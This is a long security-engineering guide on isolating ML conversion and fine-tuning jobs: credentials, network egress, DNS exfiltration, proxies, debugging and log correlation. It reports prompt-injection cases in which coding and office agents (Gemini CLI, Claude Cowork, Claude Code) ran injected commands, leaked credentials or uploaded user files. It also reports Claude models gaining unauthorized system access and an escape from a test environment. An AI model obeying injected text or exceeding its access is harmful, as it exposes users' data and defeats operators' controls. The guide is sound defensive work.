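A temporary token can do lasting damage if its role is too broad. In August 2026, Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* documented an example in the public repository for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Google's automated workflow there used the agent to sort problem reports from the public. The workflow exchanged its identity for Google Cloud credentials, so it didn't need a permanent key.

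The researchers found that an outsider could take over the workflow in four steps.

1. The attacker submits a problem report that contains instructions for the agent. A fault in the list of permitted tools lets the agent run commands it should have refused.
2. The commands read a file on the worker that holds cloud credentials in plain text.
3. The attacker uses the file to act as the workflow's account.
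4. That account has permission to impersonate other accounts, which leads to Editor access, a role that can change most things in a Google Cloud project.

The token's expiry time would not have helped much, because these steps can be done quickly and someone with Editor access can start new machines that keep running after the token expires.

Google said the project was a sandbox used only for sorting these reports, so the possible damage there was small. The permission to impersonate other accounts was a wider problem because it came from Google's official tool for running Gemini CLI in workflows. Google directed users to the tool's setup script, and Google's tutorial *Use Gemini CLI Security Extension for GitHub PR reviews* has readers copy and run it. Anyone who ran the script may have created the same permission in a project that holds valuable data.

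The tutorial recommends this method partly because GitHub then stores no secrets, only less sensitive settings. A running job still has working credentials on its disk, however. The exchange removes the permanent key, but the operator still has to choose a narrow role.

To check a role, an operator needs to look at what it permits indirectly as well as directly. The important permissions are those that let it act as another account, change its own permissions or start a program that runs under a different role. The operator can test for these by running a job with the fetcher's real credentials and having it try to read another customer's folder, delete a file and impersonate another account. Every attempt should fail. Repeating the test after each change to the system will catch permissions that somebody adds later, but only if they allow an action the test tries, so the operator still needs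 to read the role itself.

### Complexity and outages

The argument against short-lived credentials is that they replace one permanent token with several systems, any of which can fail. A permanent token works even when the cluster's control server is down. With workload identity, jobs can fail to start because the token service is down, a clock is wrong or a rule is mistyped. Tailscale concedes that systems for issuing temporary credentials "are a lot of work to set up and maintain", and that people avoid security that takes work.

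Kubernetes' move to expiring tokens shows that the objection is serious. Many programs read their token only once, at startup, so they would have begun to fail after an hour or so. The developers therefore had the server report a token lifetime of between one and two hours but accept the token for up to a year. The server also counts the programs that use an out-of-date token, so that administrators can find and fix them.

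The extension is on by default, so an administrator who expects one-hour tokens may have tokens that work for a year. The danger is smaller for a disposable worker, because Kubernetes stops accepting a token tied to a pod when it deletes the pod. An operator should turn the extension off once the count of out-of-date tokens stays at zero.

An outage of the token service needn't harm a conversion service much. Suppose a job arrives every five seconds and the token service fails for ten minutes. Steps that already have their credentials continue, and about 120 new jobs wait in a queue. The delay may annoy customers, but they lose nothing. A service that answers users' questions in real time has less room for delay and might need a second token service in another region.

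The operator shouldn't keep a permanent token as a backup for such outages. An intruder could steal it at any time, and it would need broad scope to stand in for every job.

Permanent tokens also cause outages, though less often, because someone eventually has to replace them, usually without knowing every program that uses them. GitGuardian thinks many teams never replace them because they fear breaking live systems. Automatic renewal happens so often that a fault tends to show up within hours, while the person who made the change still remembers it.

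A small team that converts a few of its own models could reasonably do without the exchange. It can create a fine-grained Hugging Face token for each repository and delete it after the job. If a token leaks, the team's log scanner can send it to a Hugging Face address that immediately cancels any token reported there, no matter who reports it. The organization's administrators can also have Hugging Face reject tokens that aren't fine-grained. A public service has too many customers to manage tokens by hand, but it can use the exchanges that AWS and Hugging Face run instead of building its own.

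## What should a job be allowed to reach over the network?

A converter should have no network access. The fetcher and the publisher each need Hugging Face and one storage folder, and an operator can narrow that access further, to a few kinds of request about one repository. To do this, the operator starts from default deny, which blocks every connection, and then allows only those the job needs. Blocking only known dangerous addresses doesn't protect against strangers' files, because an attacker can set up a new address in minutes.

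### Where to block connections

The simplest place to block connections is the sandbox. A virtual machine without a network card, or a container started with networking turned off, gives hostile code no network to send data through. This usually takes one setting and doesn't require maintaining a list of addresses.

Jobs that need some network access depend on rules set outside the job. Kubernetes' *Network Policies* explains that a pod in a cluster can make any outgoing connection until the operator writes a policy that covers the pod's outgoing traffic. A policy of a few lines can block all outgoing connections from every pod in one section of the cluster, and the operator can then add policies that permit particular connections.

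A network plugin has to enforce these policies, and if the cluster's plugin doesn't support them, Kubernetes accepts a policy but doesn't enforce it. A pod may make any connection that at least one of its policies allows, so one careless policy cancels a strict one, and operators can't write a rule that overrides it. No policy can stop a pod from reaching its own node, so any service listening there stays exposed. Most plugins don't apply the policies to pods that share their node's network. A pod may also run unprotected for a while if it starts before the plugin has processed a new policy, so operators should create the policies long before the first job rather than with each one.

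The cloud provider enforces its network rules outside the node, so they still apply to an intruder who has escaped from a container and taken over the node. But the provider often can't identify which job on a node sent a packet, so its rules have to allow whatever any job there needs. An operator who runs fetchers, converters and publishers on separate groups of nodes can give each group its own rules.

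A proxy is a program that makes connections on a job's behalf. The cluster's rules let the job reach only the proxy, which forwards only the requests it is configured to allow. The proxy can check details that the other layers can't, such as which repository a request concerns.

Any of these layers can be misconfigured without affecting conversions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a mistake in another organization's test environment left some of Anthropic's Claude models with internet access. Those models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents.

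As with credentials, an operator can look for such mistakes by running a harmless test program in an ordinary worker. The program should try to contact an outside server by IP address, look up an outside domain name, and reach the metadata service, the node and a neighbouring worker. In a converter, every attempt should fail.

### Delivering files beforehand

A converter can run without a network connection if everything it needs is on disk before it starts. Its software comes with the worker's image. The fetcher can write the model to a new virtual disk, which the platform then attaches to the converter's machine. Once the converter's machine is gone, the platform attaches its output disk to the publisher's machine. The host may reach these disks over a network, but the code inside the virtual machine can access them only as disks.

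On Kubernetes, the fetcher needs its own pod. A pod can have an init container, which runs first and prepares files for the main one. But Kubernetes applies network policies to the whole pod, so if the fetcher ran as an init container, the converter would have the same network access.

Some libraries try to go online even when they don't need to, for instance to check for a newer version of a file. If the network is blocked, a job may wait a long time for a response and then fail. Hugging Face's libraries have an offline mode that uses only local files. Running a few dozen ordinary conversions in the closed sandbox will reveal most of the required files that the fetcher doesn't download.

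### Rules by address, name or request

The fetcher and publisher can't avoid the network, so the operator has to decide how precisely to describe what they may do there.

| The rule checks | What it would let the fetcher do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric address | Contact any site that uses the same addresses as Hugging Face | Large sites share addresses with others and change them without notice |
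| Domain name | Do anything on Hugging Face, from any account | The rule can't see what the job sends |
| Individual request | Read the files of one repository, with the job's own token | The proxy has to decrypt the traffic and understand the site's requests |

Kubernetes' standard network policies filter traffic only by address and port (a number that identifies the type of service). A rule for a large public site is therefore either so narrow that it breaks when the site's addresses change, or so wide that it also allows access to many other sites. Address rules work well for the operator's own servers, because the operator controls their addresses.

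A proxy that filters by name usually checks the name a job requests against an allowlist, a list of permitted names. This is much easier to maintain. But the rest of the connection is encrypted, so the proxy can't distinguish a model download from an upload of somebody's data.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how data could leave Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work, through an approved destination. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine with a short network allowlist, which includes Anthropic's own service because the agent can't work without it. An outside researcher reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could contain hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination's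 name was on the allowlist.

Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that permits everything a site can do. Allowing a site that accepts uploads from any account also allows uploads to an attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that reads each request to its service and passes only those with the token issued to the virtual machine.

Hugging Face presents the same problem, because anyone can open an account and upload files. Hostile code in a worker that can reach Hugging Face could carry a token for the attacker's account and upload data to it. The fetcher doesn't open the model, so hostile code would more likely get in through a compromised software package or a bug in the download library. The publisher faces a similar risk when it reads a header that hostile code may have written.

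A proxy that checks requests could limit the fetcher to reading the chosen commit of the repository the customer named, and the publisher to proposing a change to one repository. For both, it would reject any token that the central program had not issued for that job. The credential-injecting proxy described in the previous section can make these checks too.

Anthropic put its proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. A conversion service's central program can match each token to the job it was given to, so the service can put the proxy outside the worker, where hostile code can't alter it.

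Redirects make request rules harder to write. Hugging Face answers many requests for large files by redirecting the client to a separate storage address. If the operator allows all requests to that address, the fetcher is again restricted only by host name. The proxy can instead follow the redirect and pass the file to the fetcher, but then all 14 GB go through the proxy.

A proxy that decrypts traffic also sees every customer's private models and tokens, and someone has to update it when the site changes how its requests work. A small service could reasonably restrict its fetcher by hostname alone and check individual requests only from the publisher, which handles hostile input while holding a token with write access.

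Rules can also limit where a credential works. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists a control that rejects operations on sensitive resources if the request comes from outside approved networks. Under this control, a thief who copied a token out of a worker could not use it from their own computer, though they could still use it from inside the worker for as long as they controlled that worker. An operator can set up this limit for cloud storage, but can use it with a public site only if the site offers it.

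### Name lookups

Before a program can contact a site by name, it has to look up the site's numeric address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. The program usually sends the query to a server called a resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the answer, it queries a server run by the domain's owner. A hostile program can therefore send stolen data to the owner by putting it in the name being looked up, even if the program never opens a connection.

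Ordinary network rules may not prevent this. AWS warns that its main filtering tools, including its network firewall, don't block DNS lookups sent to its own resolver. In Kubernetes, a default-deny policy does block DNS, but that makes many programs fail, so operators often add an exception for the cluster's own DNS service. If that service forwards lookups to the outside world, as it normally does, the exception lets a job's lookups leave the cluster again.

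AWS made a similar compromise in its service that runs code for AI agents. It had advertised the service's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", according to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust. BeyondTrust told AWS in September 2025 that DNS lookups could leave the sandbox. AWS released a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and AWS closed the route on April 15.

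AWS said it had left DNS on "to support successful execution of S3 operations". Customers had wanted jobs in the sandbox to fetch files from S3, its storage service. A converter that receives its files on a disk doesn't need to fetch them, so its operator can turn DNS off altogether.

AWS recommended the product's private-network mode to customers who wanted complete control. On April 26, 2026, Gębala found in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that this mode also let DNS lookups out unless the customer added a DNS firewall, which filters the names the resolver will look up. Customers who followed AWS's advice without adding the firewall would still have been exposed.

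For the fetcher and publisher, it is best to have the proxy make the DNS lookups. The job connects to the proxy by IP address and sends it the site's name, which the proxy looks up only if it is on the allowlist. Programs that can't use a proxy need a DNS firewall. AWS's *Using DNS Firewall to filter outbound DNS traffic* describes two options, blocking known bad domains or blocking all domains except trusted ones. Only the second is much use here, because an attacker can register a new domain for each attack.

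Some filters also try to detect lookups that carry data. They can catch a large theft, because moving 14 GB at 100 bytes per lookup would take 140 million lookups. But a 40-byte token fits in a single lookup, which would be very hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. These filters also block some legitimate traffic, and AWS's *Advanced DNS Protections* explains how to find the rule responsible. For a job that needs only two or three names, an allowlist removes the need to guess which lookups carry data.

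### Local files

Rules about remote addresses don't control which files a job can read. If a worker can read another customer's model, hostile code can copy that model into the output folder, and the publisher will then upload it using only connections the operator has approved.

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps along with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only restrictions in the agent's environment could have prevented this, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the agent from reading the credentials file.

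Limiting which files a job can read is more reliable than limiting which sites it can reach, because a job might send data out through an allowed site, but it can't send a file it can't read.

The output folder also needs to be checked for symbolic links, which are small files that point to other files. Hostile code in the converter could create one that points outside the folder. If the publisher followed that link, it would read and upload a file from its own machine, perhaps one containing a token. Anthropic warns of the same risk in shared folders, where software has to work out where a link leads before deciding whether to allow it. A publisher never needs links, so it can refuse any output that contains one.

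### Proxies and package mirrors

Jobs that install software often get it from a package mirror, a server inside the operator's network that keeps copies of public packages. With a mirror, workers don't need to reach the internet. But the mirror itself usually does need internet access, and it accepts requests from workers that may be running hostile code. A bug in the mirror can therefore give an attacker the connection that default deny was supposed to block.

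According to Borah, the way out of an OpenAI test environment in July 2026 was an internal package proxy, the only permitted network path.

The established sandboxing tools Anthropic uses, such as gVisor and seccomp, have been dependable, but its custom proxy failed in the Cowork case. Those tools have been attacked and repaired for years, unlike a proxy written for one product. An operator should therefore prefer widely used proxy software, add as little to it as possible, and update it as promptly as an internet-facing server.

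The operator can also split a mirror in two, as with the conversion job. A downloader has internet access and copies approved packages into storage, but accepts no connections from workers. A separate server gives those packages to workers and has no route to the internet. An attacker who took over the server would still be inside a closed network, but could send altered packages to later jobs, so each job should check every package against a hash recorded in the job's image. The drawback is that someone has to approve and add a new package before any job can use it.

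Workers in a conversion service may not need access to a mirror. If the worker's image already contains every package it needs, only the system that builds the image has to contact the mirror, and that system never opens a stranger's model.

The fetcher and publisher still need a proxy. It should have its own node and a narrow role, and be able to reach only the sites on its allowlist, not the cluster's control server, the image store or other customers' storage. If fetchers and publishers use separate proxies, an intruder who takes over the fetchers' proxy won't also find tokens that can change public models.

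### Speed limits

An operator can also limit how fast data leaves. The 14 GB model is 112 billion bits, so sending it takes about 19 minutes at 100 megabits a second and about 31 hours at 1 megabit a second. Other data that a thief might want is much smaller or larger.

| What the thief sends | Size | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time at 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| An access token | 40 bytes | Less than a millisecond | Less than a millisecond |
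| A set of customer documents | 10 MB | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| The example model | 14 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| A very large model | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |

Speed limits protect only large files, and only if someone notices the theft before it finishes. They don't protect access tokens, which are small enough to send quickly. A thief can also shrink the model before sending it, and a worker that compresses models already has the software to do this. Rounding 16-bit weights to four bits reduces a 14 GB model to 3.5 GB, which takes under eight hours to send at 1 megabit a second.

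A speed limit works better with a time limit. At 1 megabit a second, a job that lasts ten minutes can send at most 75 MB, about half a percent of the example model. The fetcher could work under such a limit on outgoing data, because it receives 14 GB but sends mostly short requests.

The publisher can't work under a low bandwidth limit, because it has to send 14 GB before its 15-minute token expires. The limit would have to be at least about 125 megabits a second, which is fast enough for a thief to take the whole model too. A cap on total volume, such as 16 GB per job to one repository, suits the publisher better.

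Developers of the largest models have more to gain from limiting how fast data can leave their systems, because they rarely need to send those models anywhere. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced "preliminary" limits of this kind for the systems that hold its models' weights, and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. The company expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief with extensive access to its systems would find it very hard to take the weights without being noticed. To set the limits, its staff also had to find out what data was leaving and why, which helped them detect and respond to attacks.

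The limits were still in place in February 2026, when Anthropic said they made thefts of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, lists them among the ten security controls in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without indicating which six. Its public descriptions of the limits give no speeds, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

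Anthropic said in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. By May 2026, after early discussions, the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, it reported in its safety roadmap that it had built prototypes of its main systems under such isolation, mostly to measure how much this would slow its staff down. It plans to run some models for users in isolated environments soon, so it seems to have become more optimistic, at least about running finished models.

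### Failed installs and growing exceptions

Default deny breaks some jobs, especially in the first weeks. A job that used to install a missing package when it started will fail until someone rebuilds the image with the package included. Downloads may also stop without warning when a site moves its files to a new storage address. An operator who fetches a small test model every few minutes can catch this before many customers' jobs fail.

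Cutting off a private cloud network from the internet can also cut it off from the cloud provider's own services. AWS requires a private connection point for each service the network uses, so adding a service requires more setup.

Blocked connections can be hard to diagnose. Kubernetes' standard policies can't record which connections they blocked, so an engineer may see only that a job timed out. A proxy can return an error that names the blocked site and the rule, which saves much of the diagnostic work.

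Exceptions accumulate over time because each one solves a real problem for somebody, and nobody has much reason to remove it later. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls among its remaining tasks. An operator can limit the growth by giving every exception an owner, a reason and an end date, and by restricting it to one type of job. The operator can also check the proxy's logs for exceptions that nobody has used for three months.

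Asking a person to approve each new connection is a poor substitute for these rules. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of its permission requests, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. After Anthropic put the agent in a sandbox that denies network access by default and limits where the agent can write files, the number of requests fell by 84%.

Engineers sometimes ask for a network exception for the converter, usually because it needs a file that isn't on its disk. The operator should add that file to the fetcher's list instead.

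## What changes when the job is fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning is harder to confine than conversion because the job handles private data for hours or days, often on several machines and sometimes with the customer's own code. An operator can still cut the job off from the internet and keep most credentials out of it. But hostile code inside the job can always read the training data and alter the model, because the job has to do both.

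A converter runs the operator's own program every time, but a fine-tuning service may have to run whatever script the customer sends, so the operator can't know in advance what normal behaviour is. A service can avoid much of this problem by offering a fixed training program that takes only data and a few settings from customers. Customers who need to run their own code can pay for separate virtual machines with whole GPUs.

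### Reading data, saving checkpoints and releasing the model

A long run regularly saves its progress in files called checkpoints, so that it can resume after a crash. The example model's weights take 14 GB, and training software commonly keeps another 12 bytes of working numbers for each parameter, so a full checkpoint takes about 98 GB. Saving one every two hours over three days produces 36 checkpoints, or 3.5 TB. Most operators don't want to keep that much, so they may let the job delete old checkpoints. An intruder could then delete all of them and destroy the three days' work.

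It is safer to divide the work among four programs.

| Program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Data loader | One dataset in storage | The run's data disk |
| Trainer | The data disk, the starting model and the latest checkpoint | A local checkpoint folder |
| Checkpoint saver | The local checkpoint folder | New files in the run's checkpoint store |
| Publisher | The weights from one chosen checkpoint | One repository |

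Only the trainer runs the customer's code, and it has no cloud credentials. The saver can add checkpoints but can't overwrite or delete them, so an intruder can corrupt new checkpoints but not earlier ones. A separate cleanup program deletes old checkpoints on a schedule.

These steps need different permissions on the managed services too. According to AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors*, starting a training job on SageMaker requires permission to list, read and write files in storage, but registering a finished model requires only permission to read them. Using one role for both would give registration write access it doesn't need. Even AWS's example of a role narrowed to two buckets lets a job delete files in them and list the contents of every other bucket in the account.

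If checkpoints are pickle files, an intruder on one worker could also write one that runs code on the new machines when the job resumes. Saving each checkpoint's numbers as safetensors and its settings as plain text prevents this. If the training software can't do that, the operator should at least open checkpoints with the restricted loader.

The finished model may leak data. A hostile trainer could hide the customer's documents in the low bits of the weights and wait for the publisher to release the model. A fine-tuned model may also repeat parts of its training data even without an attack. An operator should therefore restrict access to a model trained on private documents until the customer chooses to release it.

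### Traffic between the run's machines

The four machines exchange updates throughout training, so the operator can't remove their network cards. Network rules should deny connections by default and allow each machine to connect only to the other three.

SageMaker has a setting for this called network isolation. The training code can't connect to anything outside the run, including Amazon's storage, and it receives no AWS credentials, according to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode*. SageMaker downloads the data and uploads the results from outside the container, using the job's role. Customers have to supply every package and model beforehand. Two of Amazon's ready-made containers don't work with the setting because they need direct access to storage.

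Operators who build their own private network on AWS have to write its network rules themselves. For training on several machines, AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* recommends allowing connections between members of the same security group, a set of machines that share network rules. This also lets different customers' machines connect to each other if their jobs share a group, so each run needs its own group.

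An operator should assume that an intruder who controls one of the four machines controls them all. Training software usually trusts messages from the other machines in the run, and checking each message would slow training considerably.

### Measurements and the MLflow attacks

Engineers monitor a long run through a tracking server, which collects measurements such as the model's error rate. Customers' scripts often send these measurements straight to a server on the internet. In a closed network, the trainer can instead write them to a local file, which a small relay program outside the worker checks and forwards. Similarly, AWS sends logs from isolated SageMaker jobs to its logging service from outside the container.

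The relay should accept only numbers, under names the operator has approved. Twenty 8-byte measurements every 10 seconds total about 4 MB over 72 hours, enough to hide an access token or a few thousand pages of text. Rounding each measurement to two bytes reduces this to about 1 MB. Restricting access to the tracking server matters more than rounding, because hidden data is useful only to someone who can read that server. Free text, images and uploaded files need a separate route with stricter checks, if the operator allows them at all.

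The tracking server is also a target. In August 2026, attackers stole cloud credentials by exploiting a flaw in MLflow, a widely used open-source tool for tracking training runs and managing models. By default, the MLflow server let anyone test a webhook, a message it sends to a chosen web address when something happens. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, explains that the server checked the address it was given but not any address that site redirected it to. An attacker could therefore redirect the server to the metadata service and read the reply.

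The security company watchTowr saw attacks within hours of the MLflow flaw receiving its official number, according to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*. MITRE published the record on August 17, and two days later the US government added the flaw to its list of flaws under attack. Version 3.15.0 fixed it. An earlier version had added protection against this kind of attack, but attackers could bypass it.

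These attacks went straight to the tracking server, so confining the training jobs would not have stopped them. Requiring users to sign in and keeping the server off the public internet would have stopped outsiders from reaching the faulty function. Blocking the server's access to the metadata service would have protected the credentials even if someone had reached that function. If the server needs credentials to store its records, it can get them through workload identity. The role should cover only those records, not the finished models that MLflow can also manage.

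A relay can have similar flaws. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed LiteLLM gateways, which pass requests on to AI models, and reports that the attackers collected credentials. A relay for measurements should accept connections only from the operator's workers and hold a credential that can add measurements but not read them.

### Hourly tokens in a 72-hour run

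Some trainers do need a credential, for example because the dataset is too large for the machines' disks. Suppose the data takes up 20 TB and the trainer streams it from storage. The central program gives each machine a token that lasts 60 minutes and replaces it every 50 minutes, which leaves 10 minutes for retries. Each machine uses 87 tokens over the run.

The table shows how long an attacker who breaks in at hour 10 can read the data.

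| Attacker | With one 72-hour token | With hourly tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the token and leaves | 62 hours | 10 to 60 minutes |
| Stays inside the job | 62 hours | 62 hours |

Renewal makes the copied token useless after 35 minutes on average. A thief copying 1 GB a second could still take 2.1 TB in that time, so hourly tokens would not protect a small dataset. They make no difference against an intruder who stays in the job, because the job keeps receiving new tokens. In Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's training service, a job can request a storage token whenever it needs one. Microsoft's *Set up authentication between Azure Machine Learning and other services* includes the few lines of code for doing this, and hostile code in the job can run the same lines.

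The operator can limit an intruder who stays only by changing what each new token permits. If the trainer reads the 20 TB in a fixed order, each token can be limited to the next hour's data, about 280 GB. An intruder who breaks in at hour 10 and loses access three hours later would then get about 1 TB instead of possibly half the dataset. This requires shuffling the data beforehand, and it works less well if the run makes several passes through the data.

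Each renewal also lets the central program cut the job off. It can refuse a new token if the job has finished, the request comes from an unexpected machine or the monitoring system has raised an alarm. The last token then expires within an hour, or sooner if the storage service lets the operator revoke it.

The drawback is that a long run depends on the token service throughout. If the service is down for longer than the 10-minute margin, training may stop. With a checkpoint every two hours, a crash can waste up to 64 GPU-hours on these machines. Replacing tokens every 30 minutes would allow half an hour for repairs but would require 144 tokens per machine.

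Operators can also move the run to new machines once a day, resuming from a checkpoint. If each move takes 10 minutes, two moves add about 0.5% to the run. Moving the run removes an intruder who got in through a debugging session or a stolen credential, provided the checkpoint is clean. But hostile code in the customer's script or packages will start again on the new machines.

### Debugging

When an expensive run fails at hour 50, a person usually needs to look at it, so many teams keep a shell (a command line inside the worker) permanently open. An intruder with an engineer's password can use these shells to enter every run.

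The managed services offer temporary shells, but these often have all of the job's access. On Google's service, customers must enable the shell when creating the job, and it closes when the job ends. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor and debug training with an interactive shell*, the shell uses the job's account, so anyone who opens it can read whatever the job can. A job with a custom account is somewhat safer, because an engineer needs permission to act as that account before opening the shell.

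AWS can log the commands typed in a SageMaker debugging session and their output. This requires an extra program that starts with the training container, and the job's role must allow that program to contact AWS. The customer therefore has to decide before the run begins whether to enable debugging, which probably conflicts with network isolation.

Some services let engineers connect through an outside company instead. Baseten's *VS Code and Cursor remote tunnels* describes a connection that needs no open ports, with sign-in through Microsoft or GitHub. But the worker must be able to reach the tunnel service, and anyone can open a Microsoft or GitHub account, so hostile code could probably use the same service to open a tunnel for the attacker.

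Engineers also often keep failed jobs running so they can examine them. Google's guide shows how to keep one running for an hour after an error, and an example from Nebius, another cloud provider, does so for 24 hours. The central program should stop renewing the job's credentials as soon as training fails. An engineer can still inspect the disk and memory without them.

If that isn't enough, the engineer can request access to one run for one hour, with a stated reason and a second person's approval. The platform records the session outside the worker and closes it automatically. Many faults don't require live access, because an engineer can reproduce them on a fresh worker with made-up data. Faults that appear only after two days of training are the hardest to reproduce, so the operator can't ban live access altogether.

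### What the managed services allow by default

None of the three largest managed services starts with the confinement described here.

| | Amazon SageMaker | Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI) | Azure Machine Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the training code | A role that the customer chooses, with a broad standard policy if created in the usual way | An account that Google manages for the project | The compute cluster's identity |
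| Internet access | On | Apparently on | Unrestricted until the customer turns on isolation |
| Strictest network setting | No outward connections and no AWS credentials | A perimeter that blocks the internet and outside Google Cloud resources | Approved connections only |
| Easy to miss | Jobs don't inherit the network settings of the workspace that starts them | At most 20 custom accounts per project in each region | Workspaces that share storage aren't separated by default |

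Google's debugging guide has users install public packages from inside a running job, which suggests that jobs can normally reach the internet.

In 2024, Unit 42 researchers got the credentials for Google's default account from the metadata service and used them to reach all of a project's storage. The account could also request access tokens for other accounts, so it may have given them access to more than the storage.

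Unit 42 found a second flaw in how the platform ran finished models. The researchers deployed a malicious model in a test project, and its code ran under an account with read-only access. Through that account, the code could copy every other deployed model in the project directly from storage, even though Google's console didn't let users export them. These included adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. A read-only role can therefore be far too broad, and an operator should limit it to one model.

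Google fixed both flaws before Unit 42 published them, though neither company has described the fixes in detail. In its current guide, Google Cloud guarantees a serving container only permission to read its own model's files. Training containers still run under the same default account unless the customer attaches a custom one. The limit of 20 custom accounts makes attaching them awkward for a public service, because giving each of 200 customers in one region a separate account would require ten projects.

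On Azure, all jobs on a cluster share its identity. An operator can attach several identities to one cluster, but a job's code selects among them by name, so a hostile job could select another customer's. Each customer therefore needs a separate cluster.

Azure's strictest network mode is also looser than Amazon's. It always permits connections to several Microsoft services, and Microsoft's *Plan for network isolation in Azure Machine Learning* warns that attackers can send data out through storage unless the customer adds another rule. Read-only connections can also leak data, because a web request or a name lookup can itself carry it, although the guide describes them as safe. Microsoft's managed network can't log its firewall's activity, so a customer who needs those logs has to build and maintain a custom network.

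Approving sites by name adds a firewall charge, and the first machine can take about 40 minutes to start, according to Microsoft's *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation*. Customers can't switch a workspace from approved connections back to open internet access, so they should test their training scripts in a separate workspace first.

SageMaker's network isolation comes closest to the design described here, but customers have to turn it on for each job. AWS's *Network management* warns that network settings in SageMaker Studio, the workspace where engineers write code, don't carry over to the training jobs they start from it, so an engineer working in a closed network could start a job with full internet access. To prevent this, the operator can have engineers submit jobs through the central program, which sets the role and network isolation.

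## How can an attack be detected across jobs that last only minutes?

An operator can detect such an attack by labelling every log record with details that outlast the worker, such as the job number and the customer's account, and searching for suspicious combinations across jobs. Getting a person to respond can be harder. During the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's software linked signs of the attack but didn't page anyone.

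### Identifiers that outlast the worker

Security tools often group events by machine name or network address. This works less well for short jobs that reuse addresses than for an office laptop that keeps its name for years. A service that runs 100,000 five-minute jobs a day has about 350 running at any moment. If the jobs share 1,000 addresses, each address serves about 100 jobs a day, and a search for one address over two weeks returns about 1,400 jobs. The time of the event should narrow this to one job, but a small clock error can point to the wrong one. Events from a converter without a network card can't be grouped by address because it has none.

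The attacker's addresses aren't much more useful. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese site for IT professionals, points out that an AI agent can spread its attempts over many short-lived machines and accounts. A rule that counts failures per address will miss such an attack.

These identifiers last longer:

| Identifier | What an investigator can find with it | Limitation |
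|---|---|---|
| Job number | Every step of one job, from download to publication | Doesn't link one job to another |
| Submitter | The same customer's other jobs | An attacker can open several accounts |
| Input hash | Other jobs that opened the same file | Changing one byte changes the hash |
| Image hash | Every job that ran the same software, such as a compromised package | Most jobs may share one image |
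| Role | What jobs with the same permissions did | Many harmless jobs share it |
| Token number | Where and when somebody used one credential | Each renewal creates a new number |

Since an attacker can easily change a file's hash, the operator should also record the repository it came from and that repository's owner. The host or the central program, not the worker, has to attach all these labels.

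The token number is a serial number, not the token itself. knightmare advises logging hashes of sensitive values and references to secrets instead of the values and secrets themselves.

### Joining the logs

Suppose an attacker submits two jobs from one account and gets out of the second job's sandbox. Five logs might contain these records:

| Time | Log | Record | Link to an earlier record |
|---|---|---|---|
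| 02:10 | Processes | Job 4182's converter starts a program that conversions never use | None |
| 02:14 | Network | The proxy blocks job 4190's fetcher from contacting an unknown site | Same submitter |
| 02:31 | Cluster | A node requests a token that lasts 24 hours | Job 4190 ran on that node |
| 02:33 | Cloud identity | Somebody outside the cluster exchanges the token for cloud credentials | Same token number |
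| 02:40 | Code repository | The publishing account proposes a change that no job requested | The cloud credentials can read that account's key |

Each record alone could have an innocent explanation, such as a new library version, a download that has moved or an engineer working from home, but the whole sequence almost certainly doesn't. Both workers may have shut down by 02:31, so the software that joins the records has to run centrally.

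Some of these logs are off by default. According to trackr.live, AWS's Kubernetes service has five types of control log, and customers have to turn on each one and pay to store it. The audit log matters most because it records which identity did what to which object. It includes permission checks, token requests and secret reads, which the sign-in log omits, so an operator who drops the audit log to save money loses most of the evidence in the cluster.

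A cloud identity log usually names a role that many jobs share. To identify a particular job, the central program can put the job's number in the session name that AWS records with temporary credentials. For other services, knightmare suggests OpenTelemetry, an open standard for passing one identifier through the logs of different programs. A team that already uses OpenTelemetry can join these records without buying another product.

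The links between the logs can break unnoticed. trackr.live warns that the list of which pods run on which node may stop updating for a month before anyone finds out. An operator can catch this by running a harmless test job every hour that leaves a known record in all five logs, and raising an alarm if the central software can't join those records.

### Suspicious patterns and their harmless lookalikes

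A program in a Kubernetes cluster can query the control server to find out what its credentials allow. Intruders do this to learn what they can do with stolen credentials, but deployment tools, management consoles and security scanners also do it regularly. trackr.live recommends recording normal use for a couple of weeks, excluding the programs that are supposed to make these queries, and raising alarms for the rest. A converter never needs to make one, and under this design it has neither a token nor a network connection for doing so. A single query from a converter therefore means that the isolation has failed.

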